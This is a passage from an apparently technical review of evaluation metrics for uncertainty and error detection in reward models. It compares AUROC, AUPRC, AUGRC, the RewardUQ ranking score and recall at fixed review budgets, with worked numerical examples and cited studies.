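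Galil and colleagues emphasise that an improvement in a combined measure may come from a better model or a better detector, and the measure does not show which. A combined measure can also hide information that a user needs. On ImageNet, the classifier EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, but no threshold made its accepted predictions more than 95% accurate. A user who needs that accuracy would have to choose ViT-B/32-SAM, which could exceed 95% on up to half of the images.

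AUGRC seems the best single number for choosing between complete systems when the review budget is unknown. A researcher developing a detector learns more from AUROC, provided the reward model stays the same.

### *RewardUQ* and its ranking score

*RewardUQ* takes a different approach to combining accuracy and detection. Each uncertainty method it tests gives a response a reward r and an uncertainty u, which define an interval from r − βu to r + βu. The framework counts a pair as confident if the intervals of its two responses do not overlap. In other words, the absolute margin must be larger than β times the sum of the two uncertainties. Treating unconfident pairs as flagged gives the same two-by-two table as any other error detector:

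| | Ranked correctly (true) | Misranked (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | CT | CF |
| Unconfident | UT | UF |

With T = CT + UT for all correct rankings and F = CF + UF for all errors, the ranking score is

RS_α = CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT), with α between 0 and 1.

When α = 0, the score (RS₀) is the share of correct rankings that are confident minus the share of errors that are confident. *RewardUQ* describes the score as conceptually related to Youden's index, a measure introduced in 1950 to summarize diagnostic tests. For an error detector, RS₀ equals Youden's index, because both are recall minus the false-alarm rate.

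RS₀ has the same blind spot as AUROC, because it uses only rates within the correct and misranked groups. The framework's own example has two models with these counts:

| CT | UT | CF | UF | Accuracy | RS₀ | RS₀.₂ | RS₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 2 | 8 | 90.9% | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 42 | 63 | 1 | 4 | 95.5% | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

In both rows, 40% of correct rankings and 20% of errors are confident, so RS₀ is the same even though the second model makes half as many errors. The two models' scores differ for any α above zero.

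At the other extreme, RS₁ is the number of confident correct rankings minus the number of confident errors, divided by the number of pairs. It doesn't depend on whether unconfident pairs are ranked correctly. Counts of 40/60/2/8 and 40/8/2/60 (confident correct, unconfident correct, confident wrong, unconfident wrong) both score 0.35, although the second model misranks more than half of its pairs. *RewardUQ* uses α = 0.2 as a compromise.

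That compromise does not solve the problem of easily flagged errors. Model 1 and Model 2 each have 760 confident correct rankings and 40 confident errors. RS₀.₂ is 0.68 for Model 1 and 0.73 for Model 2, so the worse model still scores higher. The two scores are equal at α = 1.

RS₀.₂ can also penalise a useful detector when errors are rare. If a reward model misranks 20% of pairs, a detector with 60% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate raises the score to 0.54, from 0.40 when every pair is treated as confident. If the model misranks 5%, the same detector lowers the score from 0.78 to 0.71. The detector leaves the score about the same at an error rate of 9%, close to the 8% that *CAMEL*'s judge had on RewardBench. An accurate reward model may therefore have a low ranking score because its detector raises many flags, rather than because the flags are uninformative.

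The experiments compare four methods:

- an ensemble of 20 small output networks on a frozen language model;
- an ensemble of 8 low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust every layer of the language model;
- Monte Carlo dropout with 20 random masks, on a language model trained directly on preferences, whose probabilities supply the rewards;
- a Bayesian last layer on a frozen language model.

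Each method started from either general Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or Skywork models, with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are versions of Qwen3 already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapter and dropout methods were used only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the computation they require.

For each method, the researchers tuned settings on UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 training pairs and 1,000 validation pairs. They chose the settings with the highest RS₀.₂ among those that kept calibration error within set limits. They then trained models on UltraFeedback and two other datasets, of about 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested every model on RewardBench.

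No method was best in every setting. The starting model and its size mattered most. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when they started from Skywork, which already represents the features that matter for preferences. When they started from the general models, they did worse than the adapter and dropout methods, which can change those features during training. The Bayesian layer had the highest score in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of output networks when trained on UltraFeedback.

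The ranking score improved less and less as models grew. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence, since confident errors fell more slowly than confident correct rankings rose. Calibration error was similar across methods and usually below 10 percentage points, although the ensemble of output networks became unstable at 32 billion parameters.

The finding about starting models is useful to anyone building a reward model, but it is weaker evidence about uncertainty because starting from Skywork also raised accuracy. *RewardUQ* reports accuracy, confident correct rankings and confident errors separately, and all three contributed to the better scores. Because the models misrank different pairs, the results cannot show how much of the improvement came from detecting errors better.

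The methods also used different values of β, with 2 for the ensemble of output networks and for dropout but 0.5 for the Bayesian layer. A larger β makes fewer pairs count as confident, so the choice of β alone could change a method's rank. Varying β from zero upwards would trace a full ROC curve for each method, which is equivalent to ranking pairs by the absolute margin divided by the sum of the two uncertainties. The resulting AUROC would not depend on β.

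### When a direct comparison is fair

AUROC is a fair way to compare several uncertainty scores for one reward model, because every score is tested on the same errors. Ding and colleagues accept this use, and it is consistent with Ashukha and colleagues' argument.

The condition that all scores be tested on the same errors is easy to break by accident. An ensemble usually ranks a pair by its members' average reward, which can give a different ranking from any single member's. Comparing the ensemble's spread with one member's margin then involves two sets of errors. A tester can avoid this by choosing one ranking, such as the ensemble average's, and testing every score on the errors in that ranking. Even an unrelated reward model's margin can be tested this way.

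Numerical precision can also distort the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, probabilities extremely close to 1 round to exactly 1, so the most confident predictions become tied. Jaeger and colleagues found that this lowered the AUROC of a highly accurate image classifier on CIFAR-10 from 0.949 to 0.859, while a less accurate classifier stayed at 0.937, so the rounding reversed their order. In a reward model, Bradley-Terry probabilities round to exactly 1 at margins above about 17 in 32-bit numbers, and above about 6 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. Ranking pairs by the margin instead of the probability largely avoids this.

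If two reward models have the same error rate, the formula for AUGRC implies that AUROC and AUGRC rank them in the same order. So even if the models misrank different pairs, the one with the higher AUROC is the better system on average over all review budgets. Ding and colleagues also prove that, at equal accuracy, one model's ROC curve is at least as good as the other's everywhere if and only if its risk-coverage curve is too.

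Comparing the AUROCs of reward models with different error rates requires a common set of errors. A tester can keep only the pairs that both models misrank and the pairs that both rank correctly, then calculate each model's AUROC on those. For Models 1 and 2, this leaves 100 shared errors and 860 shared correct rankings, and both AUROCs are 0.74. The original gap between 0.72 and 0.80 came entirely from the 40 pairs that only one of the models misranked.

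A common set leaves out every pair on which the models disagree. The remaining errors may be unusually hard to detect, since judges most often shared confident errors in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests. AUROC on shared errors can therefore be lower than either model's AUROC on all its own errors, so it is not a reliable predictor of how well a detector will work in practice.

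## Is the area under the precision-recall curve better when errors are rare?

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is better for some purposes, but rare errors alone do not make it better. It depends mostly on the pairs with the highest uncertainty, so it suits a developer who will review only those. AUPRC values are easy to misread because they also change with the error rate and with whether the tester is looking for misranked or correctly ranked pairs.

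### Average precision

Testers usually calculate the area as average precision. They set the threshold at each misranked pair's score and average the precision across those thresholds. In the earlier example of eight pairs, A, C and E are misranked. A threshold at A's score flags only A, so precision is 1. At C's score, it flags three pairs, two of them misranked, so precision is 2/3. At E's score, it flags six pairs, including F, which ties with E. Three of the six are misranked, so precision is 1/2. The average is 0.72.

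Joining the points of a precision-recall curve with straight lines usually gives too large an area, although this method is correct for an ROC curve. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, explain that the tester has to interpolate the counts of flagged errors and flagged correct pairs instead. Suppose one threshold flags 120 errors and 160 correct pairs, and the next flags all 200 errors and all 800 correct pairs. Halfway between them are 160 errors and 480 correct pairs, which gives a precision of 25%, while a straight line would give 31%. The difference matters for coarse scores, such as the number of ensemble members that disagree.

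A random score flags errors and correct rankings at the same rate, so its precision equals the error rate π at every threshold, and the area under its precision-recall curve is also π. If the tester looks for correct rankings instead, that area is 1 − π. The next table gives both areas for the detector from the earlier normal example, which has an AUROC of 0.85 in every row.

| Error rate | AUPRC-error | Random score | AUPRC-correct | Random score |
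|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.996 | 0.98 |

An AUPRC-error of 0.30 is therefore no better than chance on a test set with 30% errors but would be very good on one with 2%, so scores from the two sets can't be compared directly.

Even the lowest possible area under the precision-recall curve rises with the share of the wanted class, π. *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018) gives the curve for the worst possible score, which places every item of the wanted class last. The area under that curve is 1 + ((1 − π)/π) · ln(1 − π), which is 0.01 when π is 2%, 0.17 when it is 30% and 0.59 when it is 79%.

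### A high AUPRC for the other class

The two versions go by different names. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) calls them AUPR-E and AUPR-S, for errors and successes. Many papers use only "AUPRC", so the reader has to find out which class it refers to.

Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, tested a language model as a judge of mathematical reasoning. The judge classified 1,152 steps from written solutions to 150 competition problems as containing an error or not. To measure its uncertainty, Ye and colleagues sampled ten further verdicts per step, each with its own written reasoning. They combined the probabilities of "error" and "no error" across the ten and took the entropy, which is highest when the two are equally likely. They call this measure CoT Entropy, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", meaning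 written-out reasoning.

CoT Entropy had an AUROC of 0.680 and an AUPRC of 0.885. The AUPRC is high partly because Ye and colleagues treated correct verdicts as the class to be found. They point out that a random score would get an AUPRC of 0.786.

Human annotators found errors in 129 of the steps, or 11.2%, but the uncertainty score has to detect the judge's wrong verdicts, which occurred on roughly 21% of steps. The judge's accuracy of 77.4% and its F1 score of 0.40 (the harmonic mean of its precision and recall for flawed steps) imply that it missed about 40 flawed steps and wrongly rejected about 220 sound ones. It would have been more accurate if it had always answered "no error", which was correct for about 89% of steps.

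If wrong verdicts are the positive class, a random score would therefore have an AUPRC of about 0.21, not 0.11. The AUPRC-error of CoT Entropy can't be calculated from the published numbers, but the normal model can be used to estimate it roughly. For an AUROC of 0.68 and an error rate of 21%, the model gives an AUPRC-correct of 0.88, almost the reported value, and an AUPRC-error of about 0.37.

The other methods in the same test also show that a high AUPRC-correct can mean little. One of them, which prompts the judge to estimate how likely its own verdict is to be true, had an AUPRC-correct of 0.671 even though its AUROC was 0.329, far worse than chance.

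*B-CARE* (Sabbaghan and Caragea, 2026) uses the opposite convention, with wrong answers as the class to be found. Its method finds wrong answers from language models that decide whether a text supports or opposes something. Averaged over 12 combinations of dataset and model, its AUROC was 0.735 and its AUPRC was 0.524. Its AUROC is higher than CoT Entropy's but its AUPRC is much lower, probably mainly because of the choice of class.

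### The case for AUPRC

Researchers who prefer AUPRC often cite the 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich. One of its main results is that, for a fixed set of errors, each point on a detector's ROC curve corresponds to one point on its precision-recall curve. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) states that, as a consequence, one detector is at least as good as another all along the ROC curve if and only if it is at least as good all along the precision-recall curve. AUROC and AUPRC can therefore disagree about which of two detectors is better only if the detectors' curves cross.

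When two detectors' curves cross, AUPRC can show a difference that AUROC does not. Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated the two detectors that Richardson and colleagues later used. Both have an AUROC of 0.80, but one finds far more of the positives at a low false-alarm rate. If 2% of cases are positive, that detector has an AUPRC of 0.32 and the other has 0.06.

Saito and Rehmsmeier also tested five programs that search for microRNA genes, using candidates from a worm's genome. Only 111 of the 13,555 candidates were real, so a random score would have an AUPRC of 0.008. RNAmicro had the best AUROC, 0.886, with an AUPRC of 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a higher AUPRC, 0.106. A biologist who can test only the most promising candidates would probably do better with MiRFinder, but would choose RNAmicro if they compared the two programs by AUROC alone.

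Researchers studying classifier errors have made a similar argument. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) introduced ConfidNet, an extra network that predicts a classifier's confidence, and used AUPRC-error as the main measure. On handwritten digits, replacing the plain classifier probability with ConfidNet's output raised AUROC from 97.1% to 97.8% and AUPRC-error from 37.7% to 57.4%. AUPRC-correct was 99.9% with either method. A follow-up, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), describes AUPRC-error as the measure most directly related to the task.

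A difference of 20 points isn't necessarily stronger evidence than one of 0.7 if the scores also vary more between runs. Corbière repeated the digit experiments five times for a 2022 thesis. With a small convolutional network, AUPRC-error was 36.1% for the plain probability and 45.5% for ConfidNet, and each varied by almost 4 points between runs. AUROC was 98.5% and 98.7%, and varied by 0.07 points. Relative to this variation, AUROC separated the two methods slightly better, but with a simpler network AUPRC-error separated them better.

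The thesis also argues that AUROC comes close to 100% when errors are few. This is common on easy datasets, but it happens because the correct predictions have low uncertainty, not because errors are rare.

### How the two areas weight mistakes

McDermott and colleagues reject the idea that class imbalance makes AUPRC better than AUROC. The source cited most often for this claim is Davis and Goadrich, who argued that the precision-recall *curve* can be more informative under imbalance but did not recommend the area under it.

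Their main argument comes from writing both areas in the same form. Average precision, like the third form of AUROC given earlier, is an average over the scores of the misranked pairs, so it only remains to express precision through the false-alarm rate. If a threshold flags a share q of all pairs, the false alarms make up (1 − π) · false-alarm rate of all pairs. Dividing by q gives the share of flags that are false, and precision is one minus that. The two formulas are then

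AUROC = 1 − average of (false-alarm rate)

AUPRC-error = 1 − (1 − π) · average of (false-alarm rate / q).

For the eight pairs, the share of flags that are false is 0 at A's score, 1/3 at C's and 1/2 at E's. One minus the average of these three shares is 0.72, as before.

The important difference is the division by q, which means that the same false-alarm rate lowers precision more when the detector has flagged few pairs than when it has flagged many. Suppose a detector ranks 10,000 pairs, 200 of them misranked, and an improvement moves one misranked pair up a single place, past a correct one. AUROC rises by 1/(200 × 9,800), or 0.0000005, wherever this happens. If the pair is the sixth error on the list and moves from place 11 to place 10, average precision rises by (6/10 − 6/11)/200, or 0.0003. If it is the 190th error and moves from place 5,001 to place 5,000, average precision rises by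 about 0.00000004, some 7,000 times less.

A correction higher on the list generally raises AUPRC by more than one lower down. McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that it always does, but there are exceptions where precision rises further down the list. For example, if the first two errors are at places 101 and 103, moving the second up one place adds about twice as much as moving the first up one place.

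This weighting is unrelated to how rare the errors are. It helps if reviewers start at the top of the list and stop early, but not if they need to find nearly every error. In Sabbaghan and Caragea's results, for example, predictive entropy had a slightly higher mean AUROC than a method in which a second language model weighs the evidence after seeing the first model's answer (0.719 against 0.710). The second method had a slightly higher AUPRC (0.508 against 0.503), and its top tenth of answers contained 23% of the errors, compared with 20% for predictive entropy.

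AUPRC still averages over the whole list, so a method with a higher AUPRC can find fewer errors by a given stopping point. In the same study, asking the model whether its answer was true gave a higher AUPRC than checking whether a second model's evidence favoured another answer (0.468 against 0.441), but found fewer errors in the top tenth of the list (19% against 23%).

The weighting also makes AUPRC depend heavily on a few errors. For the normal detector at an error rate of 2%, the first tenth of the errors it finds contribute about 30% of the area. In a test set with 200 errors, that tenth is 20 pairs, and a few wrong labels among them could noticeably change the AUPRC.

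### Categories with many errors count for more

Groups with many errors tend to fill the top of the list, so AUPRC mostly measures how well a detector orders the pairs in those groups. McDermott and colleagues prove a limiting case of this with two groups. If one group's scores are perfectly calibrated and its positives become ever rarer, the single correction that raises AUPRC the most will almost certainly be in the other group.

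They also simulated the effect with two groups of equal size, in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive. At each step, a program tried several small random changes to the ranking and kept the one with the best overall score. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, while selecting by AUPRC improved it in the 5% group and made it worse in the 1% group. On four real datasets about people, grouped by sex or race, the results were mixed where the groups had similar rates of positive cases and moved in the predicted direction as the rates diverged. Both the differences in rates and the effect were much smaller than in the simulation.

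For preference pairs, the groups are categories such as code and safety, whose error rates can differ just as much. Suppose a test set has 1,000 code pairs, 400 of them misranked, and 1,000 safety pairs, 20 of them misranked. The original detector gives every code pair a higher score than every safety pair, and its scores are random within each category. A developer compares it with two improved versions:

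| Detector | AUROC | AUPRC-error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.786 | 0.394 |
| All 20 safety errors ranked above all correct safety pairs | 0.801 | 0.400 |
| AUROC within code raised from 0.50 to 0.54 | 0.801 | 0.426 |

Both improvements add the same amount to AUROC, but the barely noticeable improvement in code adds about five times as much to AUPRC-error as the perfect ordering of the safety pairs.

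If reviewers can check 500 pairs and all errors matter equally, the third detector is the better choice, as AUPRC indicates, because all 500 pairs will be code. If a safety error does much more harm than a coding error, the developer would want the second detector and a separate review budget for safety. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC where several groups have to benefit, but the pooled AUROC doesn't distinguish between these two detectors. Calculating the results separately for each category would show the difference.

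### Attempts to put AUPRC on a common scale

The simplest repair is to report the random value next to the AUPRC, as Hendrycks and Gimpel did. This prevents the worst misreadings, but it does not make results from different error rates comparable. A tester could divide the AUPRC by the random value, or calculate how much of the distance from the random value to 1 the detector covers. For the normal detector, the two calculations move in opposite directions:

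| Error rate | AUPRC-error | Divided by random value | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.73 | 2.4 | 61% |
| 10% | 0.46 | 4.6 | 41% |
| 2% | 0.18 | 9.0 | 16% |

The detector gets better as errors become rarer according to the first calculation and worse according to the second, although its score distributions for errors and for correct rankings do not change between rows.

Siblini et al. (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, propose a more thorough solution. The tester measures recall and the false-alarm rate as usual, then calculates precision with a fixed reference error rate instead of the real one. With a reference rate of 10%, the normal detector gets 0.46 in every row.

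The choice of that reference rate can change which detector has the higher AUPRC. Suppose detector P finds 30% of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 1% and orders the remaining pairs at random. Detector Q finds 80% of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 20% and also orders the remaining pairs at random. At a reference rate of 2%, P has the higher AUPRC (0.14 against 0.07), but at 50%, Q does (0.76 against 0.71). The sensible choice is the error rate the developer expects in use. The method also assumes that test sets differ only in their error rate, but a harder set of prompts usually changes the scores as well.

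Precision-recall-gain curves, which Peter Flach and Meelis Kull introduced in 2015, rescale both axes so that a value equal to the error rate becomes 0 and a perfect value stays at 1:

precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) · precision)

recall gain = (recall − π) / ((1 − π) · recall).

Substituting the formula for precision gives a precision gain of 1 − (false-alarm rate / recall), which doesn't depend on the error rate. This makes results easier to compare but again hides how many flags are false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the normal detector's precision gain is 0.83 even when only 2% of pairs are misranked and nine flags in ten are wrong. Siblini et al. consider the area under the gain curve hardly usable when positives are very rare, because nearly all values are close to 1. They illustrate this with fraud data in which 0.3% of cases are positive. Reward models usually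 misrank a much larger share of pairs, so the problem would be milder for them.

Some researchers report the prediction rejection ratio instead of AUPRC. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) lists it beside the classifier's error rate. Single networks had a ratio of 85% on CIFAR-10, where they misclassified 8% of images, and 71% on TinyImageNet, where they misclassified 42%. Conveniently, a random score gets 0 at any error rate, but the ratio is usually a rescaled AUROC, so it gives no extra weight to the examples ranked most uncertain.

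### Choosing between the areas

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when it isn't known how a detector will be used, or when missing a positive is much worse than raising a false alarm. The first case covers most research on new uncertainty scores for reward models. The second would apply to a developer who wants to remove nearly every misranked pair from a safety dataset and can check many correct ones.

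They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are expensive and there is no need to treat groups equally, such as when a company selects a few molecules for costly laboratory tests. Paying experts to check the most doubtful preference pairs is a similar task, and AUPRC-error suits it if all errors are about equally serious. The comparison should use one reward model and one test set because AUPRC-error, like AUROC, can rise when a model makes extra errors that are easy to flag.

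AUPRC-correct is useful for a different task, picking out rankings that a developer can trust without review, for example as training data. It gives the most weight to the pairs with the lowest uncertainty, so confident errors lower it sharply. One method that Ye and colleagues tested measures how much the judge's sampled answers differ in meaning. With one way of comparing the answers, its AUROC was 0.616, better than chance, but its AUPRC-correct was 0.759, below the random value of 0.786. Wrong verdicts must have been unusually common among those it rated most certain, so it would be a poor way to select verdicts to trust. When only 2% of pairs are misranked, though, even random uncertainty scores give an AUPRC-correct of 0.98, and the differences between detectors are confined to the range from 0.98 to 1.

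## Which numbers describe a detector that is used at one threshold or review budget?

The most useful numbers are recall, precision and the residual error rate at that threshold or budget. To decide whether reviewing is worthwhile, a developer also needs to know what a review costs, how much harm an error does, and how often the reviewer corrects the errors the detector flags.

### Recall, precision and residual error rate at a budget

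With a review budget b, the developer sorts the pairs by uncertainty and flags the top share b. Out of N pairs, the number of flagged errors is π · recall · N, which is also precision · b · N. All the missed errors are among the (1 − b)N unflagged pairs. It follows that

precision = π · recall / b

residual error rate = π(1 − recall) / (1 − b).

Gulati and Wunder prove the second formula and point out that recall and the residual error rate are therefore not independent evidence. If the error rate and the budget are known, each can be calculated from the other.

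If b is the fraction of pairs reviewed and π is the error rate, even a perfect detector's recall cannot exceed b/π when b is less than π, because there are more errors than pairs that can be reviewed. When b is greater than π, its precision cannot exceed π/b, because some of the reviewed pairs must be correctly ranked.

The table below gives results for the normally distributed detector from earlier sections, which has an AUROC of 0.85 in every row.

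| Error rate | Budget | Recall | Highest possible recall | Precision | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 40% | 100% | 16% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 20% | 72% | 100% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 5% | 21% | 25% | 82% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 20% | 58% | 100% | 58% | 10.4% |

Recall at a fixed budget is a poor way to compare test sets with different error rates. If reviewers check 500 pairs out of 10,000, they find 80 of the 200 errors when the error rate is 2%, and about 411 of the 2,000 errors when it is 20%. Recall is 40% at the lower error rate and about 21% at the higher one, although the reviewers find five times as many errors at the higher rate.

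The precision of 82% is also higher than a calibrated margin could achieve. Such a margin never gives a pair more than a 50% chance of being misranked, so its recall at budget b and error rate π cannot exceed b/(2π). With a budget of 5% and an error rate of 20%, recall is at most 12.5% and the residual error rate is at least 18.4%.

The residual error rate covers only the unflagged pairs. If reviewers correct every error they see, the error rate over the whole set becomes π(1 − recall), which is 1.2% in the first row and 15.9% in the third. Traub and colleagues recommend the residual rate for telling someone, such as a patient, how far to trust a prediction the system has accepted. They judge the system itself by the rate over the whole set, the generalised risk behind AUGRC, because it also covers cases the system might reject.

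### When is a pair worth checking?

Suppose a check costs c and an uncorrected error costs L. If a pair has a chance p of being misranked, and the reviewer always finds the right ranking, a check averts an expected loss of p · L. The check is worthwhile when p · L is greater than c, or

p > c / L.

If a check costs $2 and an error costs $20, the developer should check every pair with more than a 10% chance of being misranked. With exact Bradley-Terry probabilities, those are the pairs with an absolute margin below 2.2. If a check costs more than half as much as an error, no pair is worth checking, because the chance of error is never above 50%.

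The best budget therefore depends on the error rate as well as the costs. With a cut-off of 10%, the normal detector should flag 3.6% of pairs when the error rate is 2% and 52% when it is 20%.

Precision can make a budget look better than it is because it averages over all the flagged pairs. At an error rate of 2% and a budget of 5%, precision is 16%, but the last pair flagged has only an 8% chance of being misranked. That pair is not worth checking if the cut-off is a 10% chance.

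A fixed budget requires only a ranking of the pairs, but the cost rule requires probabilities. Ensemble spread and distance from the training data are not probabilities, so a developer would first have to measure how often pairs at each level of uncertainty are misranked.

### The false-alarm rate at 95% recall

When missing an error is far worse than doing an extra check, a developer may want to catch nearly all errors. The usual measure is then the false-alarm rate at 95% recall, which is the share of correctly ranked pairs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of misranked pairs. For the normal detector, this rate is 57%. At an error rate of 2%, the developer would have to review 58% of all pairs to reach 95% recall, and about 3% of the flagged pairs would be misranked.

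This measure doesn't depend on the error rate if the score distributions stay the same, but it depends heavily on the few misranked pairs with the lowest uncertainty. In a test set with 20 errors, 95% recall means finding 19 of them, so the error with the second-lowest uncertainty sets the threshold. Readers also have to check which class is positive, because Corbière's thesis treats correct predictions as the positive class.

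### AUROC as an average over all budgets

Gulati and Wunder's second result connects AUROC to review budgets. The flagged pairs consist of errors and false alarms, so

b = π · recall + (1 − π) · false-alarm rate.

Now plot recall against the budget, from 0 to 100%. The area under this curve is the average recall over all budgets. As the budget grows, a share π of the pairs that could enter are errors and the rest are correct rankings, so the area has two parts. The first is π times the area under recall plotted against itself, which is 1/2. The second is 1 − π times the area under recall plotted against the false-alarm rate, which is AUROC. Hence

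average recall over all budgets = π/2 + (1 − π) · AUROC.

For the eight pairs used earlier, with three errors and an AUROC of 0.767, the formula gives 0.667. Averaging recall over budgets of one to eight pairs gives 0.729. The difference is exactly 1/16, or 1/(2N), and shrinks toward zero as the test set grows.

The average gives equal weight to equal ranges of budgets. A ten-point improvement in recall at budgets between 75% and 80% therefore raises AUROC by as much as the same improvement at budgets between 0 and 5%. (Multiplying the average share of errors missed by π gives the AUGRC formula from an earlier section.)

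Researchers in drug discovery have the same problem, because a laboratory can test only the compounds at the top of a computer's ranking. Zhao, Hevener and colleagues (2009), in *A statistical framework to evaluate virtual screening*, explain that AUROC depends on the average rank of the active compounds, so a few ranked late quickly offset those ranked early. In one of their examples, a method ranks 749 compounds, with six of the ten active ones in the first 16 places. Its AUROC works out to 0.85. A single active compound at rank 744 accounts for almost two thirds of the shortfall from 1, although a laboratory with a small budget would not test that far down the list.

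### An activation probe at 5% review

Gulati and Wunder tested whether this matters in practice. Three open language models answered problems from GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition mathematics), and each model then judged whether its own answer was correct. The baseline score was the probability the model gave to "yes" rather than "no". The alternative was a probe, a small neural network trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activations just before it gave that verdict. The probe used 32 of the model's attention heads, chosen on the training data, and needed thousands of answers labelled as correct or incorrect.

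Here are the results on separate test problems when both scores flagged 5% of the answers:

| Model and data | Error rate | AUROC: probe | AUROC: judge | Recall: probe | Recall: judge | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 0.879 | 0.848 | 48.7% | 26.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 0.858 | 0.873 | 40.2% | 30.8% | 61.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 0.813 | 0.697 | 22.7% | 12.0% | 28.0% |
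| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 0.914 | 0.822 | 25.4% | 20.0% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 0.888 | 0.848 | 17.0% | 15.7% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 0.865 | 0.696 | 10.1% | 8.0% | 10.1% |

The probe found more of the errors than the judge in all six cases, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. With Qwen on GSM8K, the probe's AUROC was slightly lower than the judge's, though within the margin of error. A developer who looked only at AUROC would have had no reason to train the probe, even though it found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors at this budget.

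The lowest recall in the table belongs to a detector that could hardly have done better. With Llama on MATH, the probe found only 10.1% of the errors because half of all answers were wrong and it could flag only one in twenty. Practically every answer it flagged was wrong. (A calibrated margin on preference pairs could not do this.)

A gain in recall lowers the residual error rate by the gain times π/(1 − b), so the same gain lowers it more where errors are common. The 22.5-point gain for Gemma on GSM8K lowered the residual error rate by 1.44 points, while the 2.1-point gain for Llama on MATH lowered it by 1.08 points.

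### The drawbacks of a single budget

The probe's advantage depended on the budget. When reviewers could check 10% of the answers, the probe was still ahead in all six cases, but two of the differences were within the margin of error. At 20%, it had no clear advantage for Gemma or Qwen on GSM8K. Because the best method at one threshold may not be the best at another, Traub and colleagues want a measure over many thresholds for developing methods, though they accept measures at one fixed threshold for a particular application. A tester who does not know the final budget can report recall at several budgets, such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%.

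Recall at a small budget is also imprecise when errors are rare. Gemma made 80 errors on the GSM8K test and the probe found 39 of them, so the 95% interval for the probe's recall runs from about 38% to 60%. Zhao and colleagues found a related problem they call a seesaw effect, in which measures that put too much emphasis on the very top of a list have less statistical power to detect that one method is better there. Choosing the budget after seeing the results would make this worse, because a tester could pick the one at which a favoured method happened to do well.

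AUROC is not a good substitute, despite these drawbacks. *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* reports AUROC alongside the error rate that remains after discarding the 20% most uncertain recommendations. With one language model, two uncertainty scores had AUROCs of 0.546 and 0.542, but the first left an error rate of 38.6% and the second 37.3%. The overall error rate was about 39.3%, so the formula for the residual rate implies that the first score found 21% of the errors and the second 24%, compared with 20% for random flagging.

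### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues built a router that is the most direct published test of how useful a reward model's uncertainty is at a fixed budget. The router sends pairs above an uncertainty threshold to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger and slower model, and the reward model ranks the rest.

Xu and colleagues trained the reward model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 preference pairs from a dataset called HelpSteer2-Preference. They gave more weight to pairs on which annotators had a strong preference. After two passes through the data, they froze the model and used a third pass to calculate the uncertainty factor

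u = √(1 + 10 · φᵀΣφ).

Here φ is a list of features of the pair, and the matrix Σ is small in directions that the training pairs covered well. Adding the layer that computes u barely changed accuracy on RewardBench, which was 87.3%, compared with 87.7% for an ordinary version of the same model.

DeepSeek-R1 receives the prompt and both responses, with instructions to consider helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and safety. It can choose either response or call a tie. For comparison, Xu and colleagues sent DeepSeek-R1 the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The figures below are accuracies averaged over each benchmark's categories.

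| Benchmark | Share of pairs sent | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

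Sending every pair to DeepSeek-R1 gave 92.3% on RewardBench and 88.1% on RM-Bench. The router therefore got about two thirds of the possible improvement on RewardBench with a quarter of the calls, but only 43% of it on RM-Bench with 27% of the calls.

Random routing is an important baseline because a stronger judge improves accuracy whichever pairs it receives. On average, sending it a random quarter of the pairs gives a quarter of the improvement from sending them all. On RewardBench, with 24.1% of pairs sent, the expected accuracy under random routing is 88.5%, slightly above the 88.2% from the actual random draw. The advantage of using uncertainty there is therefore probably closer to 2.1 points than 2.4.

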